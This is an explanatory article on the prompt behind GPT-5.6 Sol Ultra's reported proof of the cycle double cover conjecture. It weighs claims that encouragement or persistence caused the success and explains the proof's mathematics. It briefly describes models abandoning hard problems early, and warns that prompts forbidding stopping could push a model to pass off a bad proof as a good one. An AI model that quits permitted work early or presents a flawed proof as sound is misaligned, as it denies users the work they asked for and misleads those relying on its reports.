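# Encouragement in the prompt behind ChatGPT's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture

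## The proof and the claim about encouragement

The cycle double cover conjecture is a statement in graph theory, the mathematical study of networks. It first appeared in print in the 1970s and remained unproven until July 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an AI system from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proved it. OpenAI published the proof together with the prompt, the written instructions given to the model at the start of the task. A few days later, Scientific American explained the success by saying that the secret to getting an AI to solve problems like this one is to tell it to believe in itself.

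That is a claim about cause and effect. If it is right, every hard request should include a few encouraging words, since adding them takes almost no effort. Checking it requires examining OpenAI's prompt closely, then looking at evidence on how changing such wording affects models' performance on hard mathematics.

### From the preview to the proof

OpenAI first previewed the model on June 26, 2026, to a small group of trusted partners, a restriction the US government had requested. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) introduced a family of three models, of which Sol was the largest, and a new mode for Sol called ultra. General release began on July 9 and was to reach full availability over the next 24 hours, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026).

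A day later, on July 10, Ethan Knight, a researcher at OpenAI, announced on X that the model had produced the proof "using 64 subagents in just under one hour", and shared both the proof and the prompt. The technology site Kocpc reproduced the post, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* gave the same two figures. Both figures seem to rest on OpenAI's announcement alone. Neither appears in OpenAI's paper, *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture*, and the prompt only sets a limit of 64 agents at a time. The paper credits the proof entirely to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and the write-up to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, running GPT-5.6 Sol.

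Sol is a reasoning model, which means it produces a long internal chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), these models learn to try different strategies and recognize their own mistakes. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a problem, rather than during training. A user can increase it by letting one copy of the model think for longer, and GPT-5.6 has a setting called max for this.

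Ultra raises it by adding subagents, which are copies of the model that each work on part of a task. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, a main copy assigns the parts, the subagents work on them in parallel, and the main copy combines the results. The default is four agents. At that setting, ultra beat plain Sol by two to three percentage points on the three benchmarks for which OpenAI charted the comparison. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, ultra scored 91.9% and plain Sol scored 88.8%. The run that found the proof used 64 subagents, sixteen times the default number. If all 64 worked throughout, each hour of the run used about 64 hours of model time.

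### The conjecture

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. A cycle is a route along the edges that returns to its starting vertex without visiting any other vertex twice. A cycle double cover is a list of cycles in which every edge of the graph appears exactly twice. The list may include the same cycle twice.

A square with corners A, B, C and D and a diagonal from A to C forms a graph with five edges and three cycles: the triangle ABC, the triangle ACD and the square itself. The diagonal lies on both triangles, and each side of the square lies on one triangle and on the square. Every edge is therefore on exactly two cycles, so the three cycles together are a cycle double cover.

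Adding a fifth point, E, outside the square and joining it to A with a single line creates a bridge, an edge whose removal breaks the graph into more pieces. No loop can include the bridge, because a route that crosses to E has no other way back. A graph with a bridge therefore has no cycle double cover. The conjecture states that every graph without a bridge has one.

The square is an easy case because it lies flat on the page with no edges crossing. Its three cycles are the borders of its regions, counting the outside as a region. The French mathematician François Jaeger observed that this method works for every bridgeless graph that can be drawn flat. Other graphs are harder because they have no regions to read the cycles from. George Szekeres proved the conjecture for one large class, the cubic graphs (three edges at every vertex) whose edges can be coloured with three colours so that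 no two edges of the same colour meet. In 1994 Brian Alspach, Luis Goddyn and Cun-Quan Zhang proved it for all bridgeless graphs that do not contain a ten-vertex network called the Petersen graph, even with extra vertices along its edges, but the general case remained open.

The conjecture's appeal is partly geometric. Gluing a disc along each cycle in a double cover makes every edge a line where two discs meet. The discs form a closed surface, or several that touch at points, on which the whole graph is drawn with no edges crossing.

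Most news accounts said the problem was about 50 years old, which is right counting from publication. Szekeres published the conjecture for cubic graphs in 1973, Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh published an equivalent version in 1978, and Paul Seymour published the statement for all bridgeless graphs in 1979. OpenAI's paper also credits W. T. Tutte, citing only a letter from 1987. Zhang (2026) printed that letter in *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* and argued from it that the problem is at least 80 years old. Tutte wrote that the conjecture was "well established in mathematical conversation long before anyone thought of publishing it". This supports an origin before 1973, but Tutte gave no year for the conversations. The one early work he mentioned is a 1948 paper that proved special cases but, as far as he remembered, did not state the conjecture. The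 80-year figure is therefore a reasonable guess.

### The checks on the proof

The conjecture has been proved. The proof takes about two pages, starts from results known since the 1970s and ends with linear algebra, so specialists could check it line by line within days. Carmesin wrote "Yes, the proof is correct" in *The cycle double cover theorem*, a guest post on the mathematics blog The Matroid Union.

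Two graph theorists independently rewrote the whole argument in their own terms. Geelen (2026), in *OpenAI's Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem*, dated July 20, recast it as a proof by contradiction and said the purpose was to clarify the argument "to myself". Oum (2026), in *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture by OpenAI*, dated August 4, wrote a version for teaching advanced undergraduates that removes some of the more abstract algebra and makes one construction symmetric. This rewriting would probably have exposed an error, since both mathematicians had to rebuild each step.

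OpenAI also released a formalization of its proof in Lean, a programming language in which people write mathematical proofs so that a computer can verify every inference. The formalization is in a public repository named cdc-lean. Carmesin lists two other formalizations, one by Krystal Guo that covers the core argument and one that Carmesin wrote with Vaibhav Bajpai and Utku Okur.

Hušek and Šámal (2026) have already built on the result in *Exponentially Many Circuit Double Covers*. They used the system of equations at the centre of OpenAI's proof to count double covers, rather than only to show that one exists. They showed that every connected, bridgeless cubic graph on n vertices, the class Szekeres handled, has at least 2 to the power n/2 − 1 double covers.

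OpenAI's argument also proves something slightly stronger than the conjecture. As Oum explains, it shows that eight collections of cycles are enough to double cover any bridgeless graph, where the cycles within one collection share no edges. Scientific American misreported this as at most eight cycles, which cannot be right. In a graph of 20 vertices with every pair joined, each vertex has 19 edges, and a double cover needs at least 19 cycles to use each of them twice. Whether five collections always suffice was still an open question when Oum wrote.

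### Three claims in one article

The idea that encouragement produced the proof comes from *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, an article by Joseph Howlett that Scientific American published on July 14. Howlett dates both the model's full release and the proof to "last Friday", July 10. OpenAI dates the release to Thursday, but the difference hardly matters because the rollout lasted up to 24 hours.

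The wording about encouragement matters more, because it changes as the article goes on. In the subheading, the secret to prompting an AI to solve problems that have stumped humans is to "Tell it to believe in itself". Two sentences into the text, Howlett gives a different cause, writing that OpenAI's model solved the problem and "all it took was telling the artificial intelligence not to give up". Further down, Howlett lists several features of the prompt, including instructions to delegate work to as many as 64 agents and not to dismiss the problem as unsolved. Then, "perhaps most importantly", Howlett lists some "firm encouragement", which was a demand to spend at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

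These are three claims, and each could be true with the other two false.

The subheading makes a claim about hard problems in general and about telling a model to believe in itself. Telling a model this is praise, meaning wording that expresses confidence in the model or assures it of its ability, such as "I believe in you". But Howlett quotes no praise from OpenAI's prompt, and OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"* contains none. The proof therefore cannot be evidence for the subheading, though other evidence may exist.

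The opening refers to a persistence instruction, which is wording that tells the model to keep working or forbids it to stop early. The prompt does contain one. But "all it took" implies that the instruction was enough by itself, and Howlett's own description of 64 cooperating agents is evidence against that. The choice of model is also evidence against it, since nobody has shown that a weaker system would have found the proof with the same instruction.

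In the body, Howlett makes a more defensible claim, that the eight-hour demand may have been the most important of several ingredients. He cites the experience of "many mathematicians", unnamed, who find that a model will try to get out of a hard problem by pointing to humans' failed attempts. This behavior can be called premature abandonment, meaning that a model stops, or declines to try, before it has used the effort available to it. If models do behave that way, an order to continue is a sensible remedy. Howlett then concludes that the right approach seems to resemble a schoolteacher's, "a mix of affirming praise and stern directions". The anecdotes support the stern directions, but nothing in them, as Howlett tells them, suggests that praise gives a model that quits early a reason to go on.

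Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the only expert whom Howlett quotes on the prompt, and he discusses only effort. He calls most of the prompt "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort needed" (LLMs are large language models, such as GPT-5.6). Sutherland also offers an explanation in which the prompt plays little part. Experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unfound. Noga Alon of Princeton University, whom Howlett also interviewed, was surprised that the proof is short.

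Howlett reports no experiment for any of the three claims. The natural one would be an ablation, which removes one ingredient and leaves the rest unchanged. Someone would run the same model on the same conjecture with the same 64 agents, with and without the eight-hour sentence, often enough to compare how frequently each version finds a proof. OpenAI's two documents contain no such comparison either. They present one success from one prompt that contained every ingredient at once. One ingredient, which Howlett does not mention, was an instruction to assume that a complete proof exists. This is asserted solvability, which means telling a model that a solution exists whether or not anyone knows that it does. It is neither praise nor an order to persist.

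The Decoder pointed out that the model finished in one hour, so the proof did not come from eight hours of work. The demand for eight hours may still have kept the model from giving up early.

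## What the prompt says

The prompt is about 700 words long, and OpenAI describes it as the full prompt. It opens with definitions and a description of what would count as a solution. The longest part is about managing subagents, and the last few lines cover when to stop and what the model may look up. The Decoder compared most of the prompt to directives from a research lab.

### The problem and the assumed proof

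OpenAI first precisely defines a graph, a bridge, a cycle and a cycle double cover. Two vertices may have several edges between them, known as parallel edges, but no edge may join a vertex to itself. Two parallel edges form a cycle of length two. The graph may consist of separate pieces, and a graph with no edges has an empty cover. Parallel edges and separate pieces matter because proofs that work by shrinking the graph often produce them, and a proof that ignored them could fail.

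After stating the conjecture, OpenAI adds: "Assume for purposes of this task that a complete affirmative proof exists." This is a mild form of asserted solvability, because OpenAI asks the model to suppose that there is a proof and does not claim to know of one. Assuming an "affirmative" proof also removes the reason to look for a counterexample, which a mathematician working on an open problem would normally spend some time doing. If the conjecture had been false, up to 64 agents would have been looking for a proof that did not exist.

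The next lines say what the model must hand in. The proof has to cover every bridgeless graph, with no extra conditions such as being connected or drawable flat. OpenAI then lists results that do not count:

- proofs for special classes of graph
- covers in which some edges appear more or fewer than two times
- variants that limit the length of the cycles or fix some of them in advance
- reductions to another unproved conjecture
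- computer checks of all graphs up to some size
- possible counterexamples without a complete proof that no cover exists

The first item would have ruled out the 1994 theorem about graphs that do not contain the Petersen graph. The last item implies that a fully proved counterexample would be acceptable. This fits badly with the assumption that the conjecture is true, and a later line allows the model to return only with an affirmative proof.

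### Rules for the subagents

OpenAI tells the model to use "multiagent v2", evidently the name of its tool for running subagents, and allows 64 of them at a time. The largest configuration in the charts OpenAI published at the model's launch had 16. The main copy, called the root agent in the prompt, has to manage the search by a list of nine rules rather than simply assign a fixed number of agents to each strategy.

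Most of these rules are meant to keep too many agents from pursuing the same idea. Subagents are copies of one model, so they are likely to favor the same approach, and 64 agents on one approach may achieve little more than a few would. The root agent must therefore start with a wide range of approaches and hide the current favorite from most of the agents. It also keeps a register of approaches, grouped by their underlying mathematical idea rather than by the agents' wording. When too many agents are working in one group, it reassigns some. Agents may share ideas only after developing them far enough to expose their weaknesses.

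Other rules concern a common trap in work on famous conjectures. A mathematician proves that the conjecture follows from a lemma (an intermediate statement), then finds that the lemma is as hard to prove as the conjecture itself. OpenAI tells the root agent to mark such a route as blocked and to assign more agents to it only if an agent proposes a new mechanism, invariant or construction.

The rules also contain some mathematical guidance. OpenAI lists eleven kinds of approach for the agents to explore, including embeddings, structural inductions and "flow formulations". A flow assigns a value to every edge so that the values balance at each vertex, and OpenAI's published proof starts from one. This hint is weak because it is one entry in a long list and flows are a standard tool for this conjecture. Still, it gives the agents information about the problem, which praise or an order to persist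 would not.

### The adversarial audit

OpenAI requires an adversarial audit of every candidate proof, in which some subagents try to find errors, and lists seven things to check. One is whether each edge appears exactly twice. Another is whether every "cycle" in the cover is a true cycle rather than a closed route that repeats an edge. Allowing such routes would make the conjecture trivial, because every connected graph, even one with bridges, has a closed route that uses each edge exactly twice.

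Three of the other checks concern special cases that a careless proof might skip: parallel edges, graphs in separate pieces, and vertices whose removal would break a graph apart. The remaining two concern the logic of the argument. A proof that simplifies the graph may create a bridge, and then the conjecture no longer applies to the simpler graph. A proof may also be circular if it relies on a statement equivalent to the conjecture.

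OpenAI also requires the subagents' reports to contain something concrete, such as a lemma, an equation or a counterexample to a proposed step. The root agent must reject status reports, "vague optimism" and any claim that an unproved "global compatibility statement" is routine.

That last phrase is unusually specific. A global compatibility statement says that choices made separately in different parts of a graph can be made to agree everywhere. The published proof depends on such a statement, because it makes a choice at each vertex and must then show that the choices at the two ends of every edge can match. Most of the proof is devoted to showing this, so the warning was relevant. Whoever wrote it may have seen earlier attempts fail at this step, but a graph theorist might also have expected the difficulty in advance.

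### Orders to continue and limits on searching

Under one of the nine rules, the root agent must not stop when the first wave of attempts fails. Five more sentences about persistence follow the rules. The model must not return merely because its approaches are failing, and must keep launching new rounds. It may return only with a complete proof that has passed the audit. OpenAI specifically forbids it to hand in a partial result, a "best effort" summary or an explanation of why the problem is hard. The eight-hour demand follows these instructions.

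The final paragraph restricts web searches. The model may look up ordinary background and standard named theorems, but not a solution to "this exact conjecture or benchmark". The word "benchmark" is odd for a problem that nobody had solved, and suggests that OpenAI adapted the paragraph from a template for test questions. The model also must not search just to find out whether the conjecture is open, or answer that it is. OpenAI had to forbid that answer because it would have been true when the run began, and would have ended the task without any mathematics.

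### How the words divide

The prompt's sentences can be sorted into five groups by their main purpose. The word counts below include the heading and treat a hyphenated term as one word.

| Kind of wording | Words | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Organization of the search | 266 | 38% |
| Problem specification | 242 | 35% |
| Persistence instruction | 112 | 16% |
| Checking | 64 | 9% |
| Asserted solvability | 12 | 2% |
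| Praise | 0 | 0% |

Some of these placements are debatable. The list of results that do not count is classified here as part of the problem specification, but it also removes excuses for stopping. Classifying it as persistence instruction would raise that category's share of the prompt to 24%. Counting only direct orders to continue and statements of when the model may return would put the share at 10%.

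The length of an instruction doesn't show how much effect it had. The assumption that a proof exists takes up one sentence, but it could have mattered more than all the rules about managing agents.

### The missing praise

The prompt contains no encouragement, however its sentences are categorized. The word "you" occurs once in the prompt, in the sentence that tells the model how many agents it has. OpenAI doesn't call the model capable, say that it expects success, or use the common device of telling a model that it is a brilliant mathematician. The prompt mentions optimism only in an instruction to reject it in subagents' reports, which is not a judgment on whether praising a model works.

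The prompt tells the model to assume that a proof exists, which is an assumption about the conjecture, not about the model's ability to prove it. A person can be sure that a crossword has a solution and also sure that they can't find it. A defender of the magazine's phrase about belief could answer that the prompt still implies confidence in the model, since nobody gives 64 agents to a system they expect to fail. But if setting a hard task counts as praise, every prompt for a hard problem already contains praise, and advising people to add some is pointless.

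The three kinds of wording are easiest to tell apart by what they are about. Praise is about the model, asserted solvability is about the problem, and a persistence instruction is about when to stop. So "you can do this" is praise, and "a proof exists" is asserted solvability. "Do not stop" and "work for eight hours" are both persistence instructions, though only the second sets a finite amount of work. "I will tip you" fits none of the three because it offers a reward, and OpenAI's prompt contains no such offer.

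Some sentences mix praise with information or expectations. "You can prove this conjecture" praises the model and also implies that a proof exists, since nobody can prove a false statement. If adding that sentence improved a model's results, we couldn't tell from the improvement alone whether the model had responded to the praise or to the information. "I know you won't give up" mixes praise with an expectation of persistence. OpenAI's prompt is easier to classify because its sentences are blunt.

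### Conflicting rules about stopping

The prompt is inconsistent about what the model should do if it fails. Most of the text requires a proof, most plainly in the instruction "Return only when a complete affirmative proof has been found and survives adversarial audit." Read literally, this leaves no way to stop without one. But under the last of the nine rules, if no proof survives the audit, the model should report the strongest derivation it has rigorously proved and the exact gap that remains. A few lines later, OpenAI forbids partial results.

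The eight-hour sentence may reconcile these. By telling the model not to think of giving up before eight hours have passed, OpenAI implies that the model may give up afterwards, and it could then hand in the partial report. This reading is sensible, but the prompt never states it explicitly. The Decoder's account, in which the model cannot respond until it has a complete proof, leaves out the exception.

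The conflict didn't affect the published result, because the model found a proof, but it could matter if someone reuses the prompt on a conjecture that is false or too hard for the model to prove. Forbidding a model to stop, report partial progress or say that the problem is open pushes the model to present a bad proof as a good one. The audit and the permission to describe the remaining gap counteract that pressure, but someone who copied only the stern sentences would lose both.

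### Eight hours demanded, one hour used

The model ran for just under an hour, although the prompt demanded eight. It disobeyed the prompt if eight hours was the minimum for returning any answer, but not if that minimum applied only to returning without a proof.

The eight hours could also mean the combined work of all the agents, which 64 agents running at once would complete in seven and a half minutes. Nothing in the prompt suggests that OpenAI meant this, but a model could have understood it that way. Neither the prompt nor the paper says whether the model had access to a clock.

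The sentence could have mattered even in so short a run. Without it, the root agent might have given up after ten minutes, when the first approaches had stalled. Or it might have carried on as it did, because the prompt had four other sentences after the rules instructing it not to return. Finding out would require the transcript of the run, which OpenAI has not released, to see whether the root agent ever came close to stopping and what it did next.

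### Scaffolding for effort

Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of the prompt was "scaffolding" to extract effort. In AI, scaffolding usually means the tools, procedures, instructions and other structure that people build around a model to help it finish a task.

Sutherland's "most" is correct by word count if effort includes organizing the search, since the instructions on organization and persistence together make up 54% of the prompt. The persistence instructions alone make up well under half. Sutherland probably meant the broader sense, because a model that can delegate to 64 agents will usually do more work than one that cannot.

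But "effort" is too narrow a word for many of the rules, which change what the agents work on rather than how hard they work. Examples are hiding the favored approach from most agents and marking a route as blocked so that agents stop working on it. A prompt that only demanded more work might have produced 64 long attempts at the same failed approach. Sutherland's description also leaves out the third of the prompt that states the problem, though the word "most" allows for that.

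### What OpenAI left unpublished

OpenAI's paper gives no date for the run. Hušek and Šámal date both the proof and OpenAI's Lean formalization to July 9, the day before the announcement, so the run probably took place by then.

OpenAI has released very little beyond the prompt, the proof and the formalization. It has not said how many times it ran this prompt, or whether it tried other prompts on the conjecture first. It has not published the transcript, including the root agent's register of approaches and the candidate proofs that failed the audit. It also has not given the computing cost or listed any other conjectures on which a similar prompt failed. The Decoder quoted Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, as saying that AI companies attack many open problems at once, "only reporting the successes, of course".

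None of this appears to have come out since. The later work on the proof concerns the mathematics, not how the model found it.

OpenAI's later releases varied in what they disclosed. On August 1, Willison (2026) described ten proofs by an internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model. They came with Lean code and a model-written account of how each proof came together, based on unpublished reasoning. OpenAI didn't release the prompts or say how many problems Astra had failed to solve. "I want to see the prompts they used!" Willison wrote. In October, OpenAI released results on 372 problems, and this time the number attempted was known, about 4,000. But Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of those proofs came with their prompts and a compressed summary of the model's attempts.

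Earlier versions of the prompt would be the most useful of the missing items for judging the claim about encouragement. Many of the prompt's sentences forbid a particular kind of bad answer, so it reads as if someone had added each sentence after seeing that kind of answer. If so, OpenAI may have run a version without the eight-hour demand, or without the assumption that a proof exists, and seen it fail. A single failure would prove little, since the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next, but a record of several runs of each version would come close to an ablation.

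## What finding the proof required

Persistence is a plausible explanation for the proof if finding it took many small attempts rather than a new theory. The proof is short enough to follow from start to finish, so readers can judge which it took.

### Three edges at every vertex

OpenAI starts from the standard simplification that it is enough to prove the conjecture for cubic graphs, in which every vertex has exactly three edges. *Three-Bit Flows and Cycle Covers. Part I* (Kintali, 2026) proves the conjecture by the same route and gives this step in detail.

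A vertex with five edges can be replaced with a ring of five new vertices, each of which takes over one of the old edges. Every new vertex then has three edges, two along the ring and one from the original graph. This creates no bridge, because each ring edge lies on its ring, and any cycle in the old graph can be extended through the rings it meets. Once the new graph has a double cover, each ring can be shrunk back to a point. A cycle that passed through one ring twice then becomes a route that visits a vertex twice, which can be split there into separate cycles. Each original edge still appears exactly twice.

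### Labels of three bits

The next step uses a theorem from the 1970s about labelling edges with strings of three bits. Two labels add bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0, so 101 + 011 = 110, and any label added to itself gives 000. P. A. Kilpatrick and François Jaeger independently proved that every bridgeless graph has a labelling in which no edge gets 000 and the labels at each vertex add up to 000. Such a labelling is a kind of flow that the prompt listed among its suggested approaches. At a vertex with three edges, the labels must be x, y and x + y, and all three are different.

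Oum explains why such labels exist for graphs that stay connected after any two edges are removed, which is enough for the proof. A spanning tree is a set of edges that connects all the vertices without forming a cycle. Each of these graphs has three spanning trees with no edge common to all three. For each tree, there is a set of edges that includes every edge outside the tree and has an even number of edges at every vertex. An edge's label has one bit for each of these three sets, and the bit is 1 if the edge is in the set. Since each set has an even number of edges at every vertex, the labels at each vertex add up to 000. Every edge lies outside at least one tree, so every label contains at least one 1.

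The labels already almost give a cycle double cover. In a cubic graph, the edges with a 1 in the first position form cycles, since each vertex has either none or two of them, and the same holds for the other two positions. Together these cycles cover every edge, but they cover an edge labelled 100 once, an edge labelled 110 twice and an edge labelled 111 three times. The conjecture requires them to cover every edge exactly twice.

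### From one label to a pair

OpenAI's solution gives each edge a pair of different labels instead of a single label. The only condition is that, at each vertex, each label appears in either none or two of the three pairs.

If they do, the double cover follows immediately. For each of the eight possible labels, the edges whose pairs contain that label form separate cycles, because every vertex meets either none or two of them. This gives eight collections of cycles, and each edge is in exactly two of them because its pair has two labels.

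Finding suitable pairs at a single vertex is easy. If its three edges, taken in some order, have labels x, y and x + y, they can be given the pairs {0, x}, {x, x + y} and {0, x + y} respectively, where 0 stands for 000. These pairs satisfy the condition because 0, x and x + y each appear twice, and the two members of each pair add up to the edge's original label. Adding the same label to every entry at the vertex preserves both properties. This added label is the vertex's shift, and it has eight possible values.

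The difficulty is that every edge has two ends. The pair chosen at one end may differ from the pair chosen at the other.

### An example with two vertices

Two vertices u and v joined by three parallel edges are enough to show the problem and its repair. Call the edges a, b and c, with labels x, y and x + y. At u, take the edges in the order a, b, c, and at v, in the order b, a, c. The rule then gives these pairs:

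| Edge | Label | Pair at u | Pair at v | Pair at v after adding x + y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | x | {0, x} | {y, x + y} | {0, x} |
| b | y | {x, x + y} | {0, y} | {x, x + y} |
| c | x + y | {0, x + y} | {0, x + y} | {0, x + y} |

The two ends agree on c but disagree on a and b. Adding x + y to every entry at v fixes both disagreements and leaves the pair on c unchanged. If t_u and t_v are the shifts at the two vertices, this means choosing them so that t_u + t_v = x + y.

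Label 0 appears on a and c, label x on a and b, and label x + y on b and c. Two parallel edges form a cycle, so each label gives a cycle, and each edge is on exactly two of the three cycles.

This machinery is unnecessary for such a small graph, and using the same order at both vertices would have avoided the disagreement. In larger graphs, reordering is generally not enough, and the shifts have to resolve the disagreements.

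### The equations

Each edge restricts the shifts at its two ends. In the example, the pairs on edge a match if t_u + t_v is y or x + y. There are two values because the pairs are unordered, so their entries can match in two ways. Edge b allows x or x + y, and edge c allows 0 or x + y. Only x + y works for all three edges.

For a general cubic graph, OpenAI writes these restrictions as linear equations in which every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. The unknowns are the three bits of each vertex's shift, plus one bit per edge that records which of the two permitted values applies. Each edge contributes three equations, one for each bit position.

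A graph with n vertices gives 9n/2 equations in 9n/2 unknowns. Adding the same label to every shift in the graph changes none of the sums, so the equations leave at least three of the unknown bits undetermined. Since there are as many equations as unknowns, at most one in eight of the possible right-hand sides has a solution. A mathematician who wrote down this system without knowing the outcome would have had good reason to expect it to have no solution for some graphs.

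### Why a solution always exists

The system of equations always has a solution, as shown by a parity argument, which concerns whether a number is odd or even. When a system of this kind has no solution, some of its equations add up to 0 = 1. Geelen's version of the proof assumes that this has happened and derives a contradiction.

To see such a sum in the example, let x be 100 and y be 010. Edge a requires the second bit of t_u + t_v to be 1, and edge b requires the first bit to be 1. Edge c requires both bits to equal the same additional unknown. Adding these four equations cancels every unknown, because each appears twice, and leaves 0 = 1 + 1, which is true. If only one of those 1s had been on the right, the sum would have been 0 = 1, and no shift could have repaired the disagreement.

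A selection of equations from any graph can be described by giving each edge a second three-bit string, which Kintali calls a tester. Each bit stands for one of the edge's three equations and is 1 if the selection includes that equation. In the sum above, the testers of a, b and c are 010, 100 and 110. Two strings overlap oddly if they both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The unknowns cancel only if the testers at every vertex add up to 000 and no tester overlaps oddly with its own edge's label.

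That leaves the sum of the right-hand sides, which splits into one contribution from each vertex. The proof shows that a vertex contributes 1 if an odd number of its three testers are nonzero, and 0 otherwise. With the edges ordered as before, the contribution is 1 exactly when the tester of the second edge overlaps oddly with x.

- If it does, the two cancellation conditions force the other two testers to overlap oddly with x or y as well. All three are therefore nonzero, and three is odd.
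- If it does not, none of the three testers overlaps oddly with x or y. Only one nonzero three-bit string has that property, so each tester is either that string or 000. Since the testers add up to 000, the string occurs either twice or not at all, and both numbers are even.

The sum of the contributions of all the vertices is even exactly when the number of nonzero testers, counted vertex by vertex, is even. Every edge has two ends, so this count includes each nonzero tester twice and is even. The right-hand sides therefore add up to 0, so the equation 0 = 1 can't arise and the system has a solution.

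Both halves of the proof work only when the labels have three bits. With two bits, the parity step works, but only the graphs that Szekeres dealt with in 1973 have such a labelling. With four bits, every bridgeless graph has a labelling, but the second case fails because more than one nonzero string can overlap each of x and y in an even number of places.

### What was new

Kintali identifies one main new result, the theorem that the choices at different vertices can always be made compatible. The reduction to cubic graphs is standard, and the labelling theorem dates from 1975 and 1976. OpenAI notes that the proof does not need Paul Seymour's stronger theorem on flows, published in 1981. The rest of the proof uses undergraduate linear algebra.

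The Manchester mathematician Thomas Bloom called the proof "short, elementary" and said people could have found it in the 1980s. The dates support him, since every outside theorem the proof needs was available before Seymour published the conjecture for all bridgeless graphs in 1979.

The hard part of finding the proof was arriving at the right equations rather than similar ones that fail. Persistence matters at that stage if it involves failed attempts. Once someone has written down the right equations, they don't need much persistence. They could solve the system for a few awkward graphs, see that it works each time and look for the reason, which takes about half a page to explain.

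### The attempt that fails first

Bloom thinks it probably does. In comments that The Decoder quoted, Bloom imagined a mathematician who tries "the natural labelling first", checks the linear algebra, sees it fail and shrugs, having expected to fail. By contrast, "the AI does not get discouraged and keeps trying small variations".

Bloom doesn't specify the natural labelling in the quoted remarks, but the proof suggests a candidate. At each vertex, Oum's more symmetric version starts by giving each edge the labels of the other two edges as its pair. This needs no ordering and satisfies the condition at every vertex, but without shifts it fails on most graphs. For example, an edge labelled 100 gets different pairs from its two ends if it meets edges labelled 010 and 110 at one end and edges labelled 001 and 101 at the other.

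The pairs agree everywhere only if neighbouring vertices always have the same three labels. A connected graph then uses only three labels, which amounts to colouring its edges with three colours. So this first attempt proves the conjecture only for the class of graphs that Szekeres had already settled. Someone who got this far might reasonably have concluded that the method gave nothing new.

The first repair, adding shifts, is not enough if the entries of each pair have to match in a fixed order. In the two-vertex example, t_u + t_v would then have to equal y, x and 0. Allowing crosswise matches makes the system solvable. Both changes are small, and a person or a model could give up just before making either one. Bloom's story is therefore plausible, but Bloom introduced it with "One can imagine" and did not name anyone who had made the attempt and abandoned it.

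### The precursor from 1983

Bloom also said that the core ideas go back at least to *Shortest coverings of graphs with cycles* (Jackson, Jaeger and Bermond, 1983). That paper proved that every bridgeless graph has seven collections of cycles that together cover each edge exactly four times.

Oum proves their result in a few lines from the same three-bit labels. Each of the seven nonzero strings defines a collection of edges, those whose labels share a 1 with the string in an odd number of positions. Each collection has an even number of edges at every vertex, so it splits into cycles. Any nonzero label meets this condition for exactly four of the seven strings, so every edge is in four collections. For the label 100, for instance, the four strings are those that begin with 1.

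Going from covering each edge four times to covering it twice took another 43 years, and it could not be done by choosing among the seven collections. Each collection contains the edges of four of the seven labels. If all seven labels occur, a double cover has to include each label twice, for a total of 14, which isn't a multiple of four. The new proof had to let the choice of labels vary from vertex to vertex and then show that the choices fit together. The 1983 paper supplied the starting material and a reason to think the labels were useful, but the compatibility theorem was new.

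OpenAI's paper has ten references, but none of them is to this work. Bloom called the omission "a shame" and said AI-written papers often use ideas from the literature without proper citation. Bloom is right about the citation, because the paper credits Kilpatrick and Jaeger for the labelling theorem, but a reader wouldn't learn from it that anyone had used the labels to build cycle covers before. The earlier work wasn't obscure either, since it is in the bibliography of Open Problem Garden's reference page on the problem, *Cycle double cover conjecture*.

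It is harder to say whether the model drew on it. Bloom assumed that it did, because such models generally start on a problem by searching for related papers and reading them. OpenAI's prompt permitted searches for background, and the model could also have encountered the idea in training. But without a transcript of the run, Bloom's assumption is an inference from how models usually behave. If it is correct, the model started from a promising method others had developed and had less to discover by trial and error.

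### A reputation for difficulty

Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that perceived difficulty can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, because a problem's reputation for being hard keeps people away from it. Sutherland guessed that language models would keep finding "easy" solutions to supposedly hard problems.

Taken literally, this fits the conjecture badly. Noga Alon told the magazine that the conjecture had "received a considerable amount of attention over the years". Mathematicians wrote surveys and a monograph about it, and some tried approaches close to the one that succeeded. They had evidently not neglected the idea of turning flows into double covers, since Kintali describes work by Xie and Zhang, who obtained double covers from suitable pairs of flows, though only under additional conditions.

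A weaker but more convincing claim is that a reputation for difficulty can change what people attempt, even if they keep working on the problem. Someone who believes the full conjecture is out of reach will aim for a special case, and will take a failed direct attack as confirmation of that belief rather than a reason to adjust the attack. That would explain the shrug in Bloom's story. Neither Sutherland nor the magazine offered evidence of how mathematicians had divided their time, so this too is a guess.

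### Explanations after the fact

Bloom and Sutherland both gave their explanations after seeing a short proof. Almost any short proof looks findable in retrospect, and it is easy to think of a reason why people missed it.

Bloom compared the result to an OpenAI model's recent disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood gave a different explanation for why people had failed on that problem, saying that belief in the conjecture had probably limited their progress. Wood thought the experts who gathered to study the model's answer would have found a counterexample themselves if they had spent the same time looking for one.

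On Wood's account, people had been looking in the wrong direction, and persisting would not have helped. A prompt that told the model to assume an affirmative proof, as the cycle double cover prompt did, would have made matters worse.

The Decoder quoted Bloom as expecting AI systems to settle more conjectures that need only existing theory "plus a lot of patience and belief". Bloom thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems, and that nobody knows in advance which they are. The word "belief" is close to the magazine's advice, but the doubt in Bloom's account is about whether a simple method can solve the problem.

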